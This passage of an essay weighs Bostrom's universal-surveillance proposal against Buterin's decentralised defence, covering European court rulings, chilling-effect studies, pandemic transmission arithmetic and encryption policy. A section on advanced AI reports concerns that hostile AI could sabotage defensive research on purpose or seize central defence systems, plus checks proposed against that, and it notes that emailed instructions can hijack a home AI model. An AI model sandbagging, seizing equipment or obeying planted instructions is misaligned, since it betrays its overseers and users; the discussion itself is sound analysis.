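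When nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, some people prefer to avoid the worst outcome. Stephen Gardiner argued in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) that this is reasonable only if the worst outcome is realistic as well as unacceptable, and people care little about what they would give up to avoid it. Universal surveillance does not meet the last condition, because most people care a great deal about privacy. It could also lead to permanent tyranny, which would be unacceptable too.

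A large enough threat can justify measures that would otherwise be wrong, and the larger the threat, the less certain a government needs to be before it acts. But it still needs some evidence that a particular kind of weapon is likely and that watching people would stop it. The mere possibility of some unknown dangerous invention is a much better reason for research and preparation than for cameras in every home.

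### Treating everyone as a suspect

In law, the presumption of innocence protects people charged with a crime, so monitoring people without charging them doesn't violate it. Monitoring everyone does violate a broader principle, which many people hold, that the police should leave someone alone until they have a reason for suspicion. Defenders of such monitoring can point to airports, where officers search all passengers and nobody feels accused. But an airport search takes a few minutes, and people can avoid it by not flying.

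The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind 46 countries, came close to this question in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). It ruled unanimously that Britain could not indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of suspects who had not been convicted. One reason was the stigma of being treated like convicted criminals.

A year earlier, Stephen Sedley, a senior English judge, had suggested ending the unfairness differently, by putting everybody on the database. That would remove the stigma, but the court also objected that the existing scheme was "blanket and indiscriminate", and a universal database would make that problem worse.

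Surveillance involves the same choice. The state can tag everyone, which burdens the whole population but accuses nobody, or it can keep a watch list, which burdens few people but singles them out without a trial. Nearly all the alarms would be false under either system, so it would be unfair to make someone prove their innocence because of an alarm.

### Necessity and proportionality in court

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only in accordance with the law, for an approved aim such as national security, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges ask whether the measure meets a pressing need and whether the harm it does is proportionate to its purpose.

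They applied this test to mass surveillance in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The case concerned a programme revealed by Snowden, in which the British agency GCHQ intercepted internet traffic in bulk and searched it using "selectors" such as email addresses. The court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk. But because the intrusion grows as the process moves from collecting data to examining particular people's messages, it required "end-to-end safeguards" at every stage. It found three fundamental defects in the British system:

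- No body independent of the government authorised the interception.
- Applications for warrants did not state the categories of selectors that analysts would use.
- Analysts did not need prior internal approval for selectors linked to a particular person.

The system also gave too little protection to journalists' sources. Britain had updated its rules in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 by the time of the judgment (Voorhoof 2021, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*).

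The court upheld the rules for receiving intelligence from foreign agencies, but four judges dissented in a *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues, 2021). Another judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, wrote that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe".

All three defects are about procedure. The judgment deals much more with who must approve a search than with how much of a population a state may watch. The threat of a catastrophe would push judges further towards procedure. Once a government says that a billion lives are at stake, almost any loss of privacy looks proportionate, so judges would have to ask instead whether a milder measure would work and whether the safeguards are adequate. They can examine safeguards but are poorly placed to test a secret claim about a future weapon.

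Two other rulings set firmer limits. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police used facial recognition to find a man who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

The European Union's Court of Justice came close to a threshold view in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), when it held that a government may make companies keep everybody's traffic and location data only if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. A permanent system to guard against inventions that nobody has yet imagined would probably fail this test, but a temporary one set up after somebody had published the recipe for a weapon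 might pass.

### Does being watched silence people?

Judges also need to know how much harm surveillance does. Part of the harm is the "chilling effect", where people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences.

The best-known study, Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), examined whether Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 changed what people read on Wikipedia. Penney tracked monthly views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

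To allow for existing trends, he fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The gap between them suggested an immediate fall of more than 30 per cent. But fighting in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months. Without the Hamas data, the immediate fall was just under 25 per cent. In the same data, monthly views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

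The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to challenge it. His *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) pointed out that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have caused the peak. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in data up to 2018. A review in The Signpost, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), noted that Penney had counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones.

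Salzberg was working for one side, but the objection about timing is a good one and leaves little support for a lasting effect. A smaller, temporary effect remains plausible. The Signpost mentions an earlier study which found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent after the same disclosures.

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because the researchers decide who is reminded of surveillance. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), sent 827 Swiss internet users up to 19 messages over six weeks, each with a news article on a sensitive topic. They randomly varied whether the article mentioned the tracking of people's data. After reading about tracking, participants rated their comfort with sharing an opinion online 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, and the odds that they felt comfortable searching for information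 on the topic fell by 13 per cent. But participants who happened to get more articles about tracking were not consistently less comfortable overall, so the effect may wear off quickly.

In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the state monitors the internet and imprisons critics. Some participants first read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity. This raised the share who declined to answer sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. Among people who followed foreign media, the increase was 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 among the rest. Assuring participants that encryption protected their answers made no measurable difference. Even without a reminder, 28.6 per cent would not say whether protest was justified.

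These effects are small, but the experiments tested only small interventions. A reminder of surveillance adds little for someone who already assumes the government is watching, and no experiment has come close to making people wear a camera at home. Surveys of ordinary citizens may also miss the people surveillance could harm most. Computer Weekly describes a United Nations study that gathered evidence from human rights defenders, journalists and others in 84 states who had been targets of digital surveillance. The study found damage to their ability to organise and sustain movements, but it cannot show how common such damage is because it selected people who had been targeted.

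Having software do most of the watching might not help. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy because it is not sentient. But in the four experiments of *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, people felt less autonomous and resisted more when monitored and evaluated by an algorithm than by a person, who can at least listen to an explanation.

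*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people weigh their wish to dissent against the punishment they expect. In the model, when surveillance is perfect, whether people speak out depends on how bold they are and no longer on how much they want to dissent. If real people behave like this, a government would stop hearing from its more timid critics, however serious their complaints. That would also weaken the legal safeguards, because courts can correct an abuse only if somebody is willing to report it.

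## Can decentralised defence make surveillance unnecessary?

The police need to catch nearly every plotter only if nearly every attack they miss is a catastrophe. Buterin's answer to Bostrom is to make attacks less catastrophic. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) discusses a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published that April, in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. He writes that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Armour means anything that reduces the harm an attack can do, such as clean indoor air, fast vaccines and software without exploitable flaws.

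Buterin doubts that global surveillance could work. It requires a single power able to watch everyone in every country, and no state can do that. A state that tried to gain this ability would alarm its rivals, who would arm themselves in response. A powerful AI might also take over a central defence system and use it to attack.

In the formula N × p × q × (1 − r), armour lowers q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and reduces the harm from attempts that do succeed. Suppose that 80 people a year try to release a deadly pathogen, and that without armour every release becomes a catastrophe. To keep the yearly risk at 1 per cent, the police can miss only one plot in 8,000. If armour contains 99 releases in 100, they can miss one in 80. If it contains 9,999 in 10,000, they don't need to catch anyone. But these figures hold only if attackers don't adapt. Someone who knows that every building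 filters its air will look for a pathogen that spreads by touch or in food.

### Is the centre a source of risk?

In *d/acc*, Buterin replies to the freedom tag by arguing that the centre is often the source of risk, and he supports this with three claims about Covid. He says that the virus may have leaked from a laboratory, that the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to accept airborne spread, and that compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that could last for decades.

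People dispute all three claims. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. Buterin's earlier essay, *My techno-optimism*, said more cautiously that the virus "may or may not have leaked". The WHO did announce in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne, but its website described airborne spread by the end of April 2021, so the delay was closer to one year than several. Mandates had benefits as well as costs. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer estimated in *The Lancet Public Health* that requiring Covid certificates raised vaccination in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland.

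The WHO's mistake is his best example. Japan's government was already advising people to avoid closed and crowded spaces in March 2020, and it could do so because the WHO had no power to overrule it. The laboratory example helps him less, because if a leak did start the pandemic, one obvious remedy would be closer supervision of laboratories.

### A pandemic with and without armour

Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

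If a pathogen has a reproduction number of 5, cleaner air that cuts transmission by 60 per cent lowers it to 2. Suppose people also wear masks 60 per cent of the time, and a mask halves the amount of pathogen its wearer breathes out and the amount they breathe in. On average, masking then multiplies the risk of transmission by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for each side of an encounter, so the reproduction number falls to 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98.

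That result requires everyone to wear a mask some of the time. If the same 60 per cent of people always wear one and the rest never do, the unmasked are more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on. The reproduction number is then 2 × (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4) = 1.10, and the outbreak keeps growing. More than two-thirds of people would have to wear masks to stop it.

The table shows what this would mean in a world of 8 billion people if the disease killed half of those it infected, nobody was immune, no vaccine arrived and people did not otherwise change their behaviour.

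| Defences | Reproduction number | Share of people who catch it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99% | 4.0 billion |
| Clean air | 2 | 80% | 3.2 billion |
| Clean air, and the same 60% always wear masks | 1.10 | 14% | 0.6 billion |
| Clean air, and everyone wears a mask 60% of the time | 0.98 | Outbreak dies out | About 25 for each person the attacker infects |

Clean air alone does little to reduce the final toll, because a disease with a reproduction number of 2 would still infect most people. Adding masks brings the toll below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion, even where the outbreak keeps growing. The same problem with partial reductions weakens an example Buterin gave in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagined a plague with a reproduction number of 18 and suggested that filtering might bring it down to 9 or less, but at 9, more than 99.9 per cent of people would still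 catch it.

Slower spread does give people more time to respond. If each round of infection takes five days, an outbreak grows from 100 cases to a million in about four weeks at a reproduction number of 5, and in more than nine weeks at 2. *My techno-optimism* expresses hope for a system that could get a targeted vaccine to people worldwide within a month of a pandemic's start. With clean air, such a vaccine would arrive while most people were still uninfected.

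By 2025 Buterin was more ambitious. He suggested that several defences together might cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. Better air would contribute a factor of 4, tests that tell people almost at once that they are infected a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. He concluded that even measles could no longer spread. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so his conclusion is about right for a factor of 18, but at a factor of 10 measles would still spread in such a population.

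### Do filters and masks work that well?

*Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a 2026 review, found that filters strongly reduced airborne particles and, in some studies, infections or absences. In one trial it mentions, purifiers in 95 Italian classrooms cut air pollution by 28 per cent and absences by 11 per cent.

Results in care homes have been more disappointing. *Cluster randomized controlled trial (RCT) of Air Filtration to prevent Respiratory Infections* describes a trial that randomly assigned 43 of 90 homes, with 1,158 residents in all, to have portable filters in bedrooms and communal rooms. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* reports that the trial found no evidence of fewer respiratory infections. Two earlier reviews had reached the same conclusion about portable filters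 in private homes and offices.

Ultraviolet lamps, which kill microbes in the air, did slightly better. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, a trial in Australia, the lamps made no significant difference in the main comparison, but a second analysis covering the whole study found 12.2 per cent fewer infections. *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* reports on 81 nursing homes that added ultraviolet purifiers to their air conditioning. Covid cases fell by 1.69 per 1,000 residents a week, but the plausible range was from a fall of 4.32 to a rise of 0.95.

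These trials are a harsh test of Buterin's idea. Staff wash and feed residents at close range, where a filter across the room helps little, and staff and visitors bring in infections from places with no filters. If a whole city cleaned its air, the visitors would be healthier too. Nobody has tried that, so there is no direct evidence for or against the hoped-for 60 per cent cut. If a citywide programme achieved only 12 per cent, the reproduction number in the example would fall from 5 to 4.4. Even if everyone also wore a mask, it would be about 1.1, still high enough for the outbreak to grow.

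The assumption about masks is doubtful too. During the Covid pandemic, researchers running a trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh handed out free masks and promoted them for weeks. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. People would presumably take more care against a disease that killed half its victims. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if Covid's death rate had been 45 per cent, everyone would have agreed to shut everything down early in 2020.

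Better masks would also help. If a mask blocked 80 per cent in each direction instead of half, the reproduction number would fall to 0.85 with clean air, even if the same 40 per cent of people never wore one.

### Do mountains make people free?

Buterin also claims that free institutions do best where defence is easy. *My techno-optimism* attributes Switzerland's survival as a liberal, decentralised country partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. It also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples long stayed out of reach of the surrounding states. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, people had to conquer or be conquered. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin made a similar argument about islands, drawing on the historian Sarah Paine, and said that technology should make the world "look more like mountains and rivers".

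Some statistical evidence supports the claim about islands. The economist Heather Congdon Fors found in 2014 that island states have better institutions on average, though they also tend to be small, which may explain some of the difference. But the exceptions are many. Mongolia, on the steppe between Russia and China, has been a democracy since the early 1990s, while neither Cuba, an island, nor mountainous North Korea is one. The Alps did not stop a French army from conquering Switzerland in 1798, and Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that civil war is more common in mountainous countries, where rebels can hide.

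Mountains that keep outsiders away do not protect a community's members from their own rulers. Buterin partly accepts this. *My techno-optimism* concedes that where the central power is far away, local strongmen may "steal and oppress", and *d/acc* contrasts Swiss defence with the lords and castles of feudalism. A castle is an excellent defence for whoever owns it, so it matters who controls a defence as well as how strong it is. An air filter is much less like a castle than an army or a police database is, because it protects everyone in the room and gives its owner no power over them.

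It is easier to support the narrower claim that decentralised defence would give governments fewer reasons for surveillance. Governments usually take emergency powers after a successful attack, as Britain did after the Birmingham bombings, so defences that prevent disasters also remove occasions for taking those powers. *My techno-optimism* similarly argues that faster vaccines would leave less reason to pursue people for spreading disease, and that a more secure internet would leave less reason to invade privacy to pursue each hacker.

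Decentralised defence still involves some compulsion and some monitoring. Most landlords would install air filters only if building codes required it. *d/acc* describes a pocket device that could detect a new virus from a single breath, which would also reveal who is ill. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, restricting their movements, to stop them from protesting about frozen deposits. Buterin proposes protecting health data with cryptography.

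### Weapons without an affordable defence

Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come first, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks and tools for detecting secret weapons programmes. He notes that even gaining a month can be worthwhile if the danger continues until a defence is ready. But he considers this approach incomplete, since some weapons may permanently keep their advantage over defences.

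Nielsen (2023) shares this worry in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, where he calls such weapons "recipes for ruin". He finds d/acc very sensible if none exist, but only a good start if some do. He suspects the only sensible protection would be never to learn the recipes. That would be hard to arrange without somebody controlling research.

Buterin accepts that defences have limits. He wrote in *My techno-optimism* that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear literal body armour. In his response to AI 2027, he admits that his biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which our immune systems might fail to recognise. He replies that neither could wipe out humanity suddenly, and that defences against them are easier to imagine. That answers the AI 2027 scenario but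 not Bostrom, whose threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, whether sudden or not.

He also suggests that a good chance of partial failure would deter an already powerful AI from attacking. That risk would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential targets is better where possible, but argues that sometimes it is not possible. Societies hunt murderers because they could never make everyone impossible to kill, and he wants to choose between the two approaches case by case. The comparison is fair, but it does not justify Bostrom's freedom tag. The police mostly look for murderers after a crime or a warning, and societies tolerate the murders they fail to prevent because each one kills few people. Bostrom's argument is about weapons so destructive that a society could not survive similar failures.

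Some defensive technologies could also help attackers. Buterin suggested to 80,000 Hours that every village might have a "bio printer" able to make new vaccines. Bostrom, by contrast, wants DNA synthesis confined to a few monitored companies. A printer that makes a vaccine from downloaded instructions might also make parts of a virus. If somebody has to restrict what it can print, the defence is no longer fully decentralised. Nielsen finds it surprisingly hard in general to separate defensive technologies from offensive ones, because most have both uses.

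### Who will build it in time?

A filter only helps if it is installed before the attack. Replying to Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had yet built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions chatbots sometimes encourage. He also pointed out that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down risky research on viruses, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

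Buterin had made much the same complaint to 80,000 Hours a year earlier. He said many useful measures would need "zero authoritarianism and maybe at most $5 billion of government money", but governments were still not taking them. Bostrom's freedom tags, at 140 dollars a person a year, would cost that much every two days. This comparison understates the cost of decentralised defence, because 5 billion dollars is about 60 cents a person, enough to get some technologies ready but not to equip the world's buildings. Still, governments that neglect measures this cheap and popular may not install enough defences before an attack.

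Nielsen attributes the neglect to safety being a public good. It benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so companies supply too little. The makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He criticises Buterin for not saying how to make safety profitable. *d/acc* has since offered a partial answer, which is to hold owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Such liability would give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a reason to secure their systems, but it would not pay for clean air in a school.

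People may also fail to use the defences available to them. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post guessed that fewer than 1 per cent would prepare for a biological attack. This is a serious problem for masks and home testing, but less so for clean air, which protects even people who have never thought about it. *My techno-optimism* recounts that Buterin's charity Balvi, which funds work against airborne diseases, takes its inspiration from the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply. The engineers did not have to persuade each household to boil its water, but the public works took decades.

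### What if advanced AI arrives first?

There may not be decades in which to build these defences. Buterin acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that critics call his programme fine if superhuman AI is fifty years away but useless if it is five. He answered that he gives some weight to both timelines, and that anyone who wants to delay AI should have something to do with the extra time. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more time for defence.

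Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree more deeply about who would build the defences. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could put filters and sensors in buildings. Kokotajlo replies that by then there may be no second AI that anyone can trust. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or crush them, and any remaining competitor to have cut corners on safety. The researcher Abram Demski adds that AI systems would do the defensive research, and hostile ones could do it badly on purpose.

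In the same discussion, Tom Davidson suggests that a company could check the AI's list of defences by asking human experts for the fifty most promising ones and comparing the two lists. A glaring omission from the AI's list would look suspicious, and the company could retrain the system. Kokotajlo doubts that employees would agree on what an omission meant, since they could always explain it as an honest difference of opinion.

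Kokotajlo is probably right that defences alone would not contain a hostile superintelligence, which could look for whatever the defenders had missed. His objection has less force against human attackers. A person with an AI assistant still has to grow and release a pathogen, and an air filter removes the pathogen whether a person or an AI designed it. By Bostrom's own account, the Panopticon would take many years to build, so if AI arrives within five years, neither the surveillance system nor the defences will be complete. Kokotajlo favours international regulation of AI development, and Buterin also wants AI to slow down, if necessary through a temporary cut in computing power.

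### Which dangers does armour cover?

Armour works best against cyberattacks, because owners can repair the flaws that attackers exploit. Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because developers will be able to run the same AI bug-finders as attackers and fix what they find before releasing their software. He offers thin evidence for this, a chart of falling error rates that he had an AI tool compile. His reasoning is stronger, but it depends on defenders getting the tools first and people installing the fixes. He expects flaws to persist in less important software, and where a program runs as written but doesn't do what its author intended.

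Decentralised defence could also cover many airborne pathogens, if the defences work about as well as he hopes. People would remain exposed to pathogens that spread very easily or by non-airborne routes, and to those against which no vaccine arrives in time. Drones are partly covered, since defenders can stop some of today's models but have no good defence yet against swarms of tiny ones.

Armour helps least against Bostrom's easy bomb, because nobody can shield a city from a nuclear explosion at a reasonable price. It could still help the survivors. *My techno-optimism* notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, which local food and power could partly replace. Attackers might then have to destroy more cities to bring civilization down. But on Bostrom's logarithmic assumption, doubling the number of bombs needed would reduce the risk by only 5 or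 10 per cent. No known defence against bombs is comparable to pushing a plague's reproduction number below 1, which can cut its toll from billions to thousands.

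## Does strong privacy technology protect society or shelter attackers?

Unlike an air filter, encryption can help an attacker, because it keeps out the police as well as thieves and foreign spies. Buterin and other decentralists still count it as a defence, because it helps protect people from robbery, blackmail and control without putting anyone in charge of them.

### Buterin's reasons

One reason Buterin gives in his essay "Why I support privacy", published on 14 April 2025, is that "whoever has the information has the power", as McDonald (2025) quotes him in *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can’t Be Trusted*. He therefore rejects the usual compromise, in which only authorised officials may look at people's data. According to BlockTempo, he objects that private companies often hold such data, that people sell it illegally, and that it can leak when hackers break in or a regime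 changes. He thinks it is safest never to collect the data in one place.

He also argues that many institutions work only because people cannot prove what they did. Suppose a bad policy would cost a voter $10,000, and one vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. Voting against the policy is then worth 10 cents to a selfish voter, so a $5 bribe outweighs it. With a secret ballot, the voter can take the $5 and still vote as they like, so the buyer has no reason to pay. Threats fail too, because nobody can check whether the voter complied.

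Buterin supports this with the game theory concept of the "core", the set of agreements that no group could improve on by making a separate deal. If three people divide $90 by majority vote, the core is empty. When A and B agree to take $45 each, C can offer A $60 and keep $30. B, now left with nothing, can offer C $45, and the bargaining never settles. Secrecy makes such deals hard to enforce, because no one can check how a partner voted. But legislators vote in public so that voters can hold them to account, and few people want that to change. This is a good argument for keeping particular acts private, but a weaker one for keeping everything on a phone private.

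His remaining reason is that decentralised defence needs data that people share only when they trust that it is safe. After officials in Zhengzhou used health codes to stop a protest, for example, a resident with a cough had a reason to avoid getting tested.

### What the tools hide

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the phones in the conversation can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, so a hacker who breaks into the company or a police officer with a warrant cannot get a readable copy there.

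Encrypted computation lets a server work on data it cannot read. In a simple example, someone who wants a server to add 30 and 40 could add the secret numbers 512 and 268 to them and send 542 and 308. The server returns 850, and the sender subtracts the secret total of 780 to get 70. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to any calculation, but it is very slow. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, writes that anyone who can afford to run an AI model remotely in this way can also afford to run it at home. Special chips that hide their contents even from the server's owner are faster, but he warns that people break them "all the time".

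Buterin fears that people will lose the privacy they gained from encryption by giving cloud AI access to their whole lives, so he runs an open-weight model on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. He finds laptop models good enough for transcription, translation and summaries. When his model could not write a difficult piece of cryptographic code, he sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at the first attempt. A stranger can still turn a home model against its owner by sending an email with instructions that the model follows. Buterin's assistant can read his messages but needs his approval before it writes to anyone else.

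| Tool | What it hides | From whom | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | The contents of messages | The company that carries them, and anyone who hacks it or gives it orders | Often who writes to whom and when; everything on an unlocked phone |
| Encrypted computation | Data sent away for processing | The server's owner | The fact that someone sent a request |
| AI on one's own device | Questions, documents and answers | AI companies, and anyone who can demand their records | Any web searches the model makes; the device itself, if someone breaks in |

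### What investigators lose

Police and security agencies complain that encryption stops them from reading evidence even when a judge has approved the search. The Zazi case supports their complaint. If Zazi and the al-Qaeda courier he emailed had used end-to-end encryption, the NSA might have seen that somebody was writing to the courier, but it would have had to break into one of their devices to read the messages.

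Encryption can also delay investigations. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI needed more than four months to get into his iPhones, where it found evidence of long contact with al-Qaeda. Any accomplices would have had those months to flee or attack again.

The agencies have sometimes exaggerated the problem. The FBI said it had been unable to open almost 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had miscounted. The Washington Post put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000.

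Investigators can also get around encryption by hacking phones. In 2020 French and Dutch police put malware on the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with drug traffickers, and read the messages. By 2023, the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, according to Europol. In a talk that de Silva-Weeramuni (2026) transcribed in *Bruce Schneier on why encryption is important*, the cryptographer Schneier said that the NSA could get into his phone through some software flaw if it wanted to. In his view, encryption "forces the eavesdropper to pick targets". Police can still investigate a suspect, at some expense, but encryption makes it very hard to read everybody's messages.

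AI could weaken that protection by making break-ins cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in to the simulated company network cost $50. At that price per person, getting into every American's devices would cost $17 billion, about a sixth of what the country spends on intelligence each year. A phone is a different target from a company network, and a flaw used against millions of people would soon be found and fixed. Still, break-ins may not stay expensive enough to force agencies to choose their targets.

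The mathematics may also fail. In November, rumours spread that AI companies had found a way to break the most widely used encryption. The result Anthropic announced was a quantum algorithm for certain lattices, the mathematical grids behind some newer encryption. Gagliardoni (2026), in *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger*, dismissed the alarm. Days later, Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reported a more practical warning. The Ethereum Foundation had said that BN254, a curve used in many zero-knowledge proofs, was insecure, and had told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who paid whom, to withdraw their money.

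### A way in for the police

Governments that want to read encrypted messages usually ask for a way in that only they can use. In 2015, fifteen leading cryptographers and security researchers argued in *Keys Under Doormats* that nobody knows how to build one safely. Good messaging systems delete each key after use, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed police access would require keeping a key that can still decrypt them. It would also make the system more complex, which makes mistakes harder to find, and create a store of keys that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

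If one government can demand access, others will too. Suppose 30 governments have access, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of having its keys stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then about 26 per cent a year and 95 per cent over a decade.

In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials at the British agency GCHQ, proposed that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation, much as it adds a new member to a group chat. The encryption would stay intact. Critics replied that the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and that anyone who gained control of the feature could eavesdrop on anyone they chose.

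Intruders have reached lawful-access systems before. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies. That November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China could use that information to learn which of its agents the Americans had noticed. CISA then advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications.

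The case shows how much intruders can gain from a lawful-access system once they are inside a network. It does not show that the wiretap law let them in, because the hackers mostly got in through known flaws in ordinary network equipment. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the lawful-access system itself, switching on wiretapping software in Vodafone's exchanges and listening to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

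### Britain's demand on Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers order a company to make its services accessible to investigators, and the company may not reveal the order (Privacy International, *PI Apple TCN Challenge*). In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple such an order concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud accounts. The setting keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the stored data even after a lawful request, according to The Record. The order covered users worldwide, according to FIPR (2025), a British research foundation. A tribunal document suggests that it extended to everything stored on iCloud, although Computer Weekly notes that the document rests on "assumed facts".

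Apple withdrew the option from new British users that February instead of building a way in. Apple can therefore read more of what those users store and can hand it over, so the government got part of what it wanted. A hacker who broke into Apple's systems could also read more of those users' data.

In August 2025 American officials announced that Britain had dropped the demand. By October the Home Office had reportedly issued a second order, limited to British users. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, said this was no better. Liberty (2026) reported in August that Apple had since brought another complaint to the tribunal that hears surveillance cases. The government responds that its powers have legal safeguards and that it uses them only where necessary and proportionate, according to CADE Project's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data*.

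The European Court of Human Rights has been sceptical of demands to decrypt private messages. *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned a Russian order that the messaging company Telegram help decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. The court held that the legal duty to decrypt was disproportionate.

### Scanning messages in the European Union

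In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to search private messages for child sexual abuse material. On an encrypted service, the search would have to happen on the phone, before the message is encrypted. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, left these orders out of its position in November 2025. The European Parliament's 2023 position allows such orders but exempts end-to-end encrypted messages.

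Temporary rules had meanwhile let companies scan voluntarily. In March 2026 the Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, and the rules lapsed on 3 April (eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*). The EU restored them in July, and they now run until 2028 (CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). Talks on the permanent law continue, and a preparatory paper from the Council of the EU (2026) mentions compromise texts on detection, so compulsory scanning may still be possible.

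Searching for known images is a narrow task, because software can compare each picture with a list. No such list exists for terrorist plots, so finding them would require a language model on the phone that reads every message for meaning. The progress that lets Buterin run AI privately on a laptop also makes this easier. The government would not have to pay for the scanning, because the phone's owner would supply the chip and the electricity.

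### Cameras that see the keyboard

Bostrom's freedom tag would bypass privacy technology such as encryption by filming the plotter's screen and hands. In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, Alston and Carugati distinguish privacy, the protected sphere in which people can act largely out of the state's sight, from opacity, how much the state actually fails to see. They treat opacity as a product of institutions and individual behaviour as well as technology. A country could permit every kind of encryption and still have almost no opacity if its laws made everyone wear a camera.

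Bostrom is right about this, but the tags would also put far more at risk than the American wiretap systems did. Their cameras would film every keyboard, and so would record every password people typed. Someone who broke into the recordings could use those passwords to get into the computer systems of banks and power stations, or could learn the techniques that the system was supposed to contain by watching a virologist at work.

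### The plotter nobody can read

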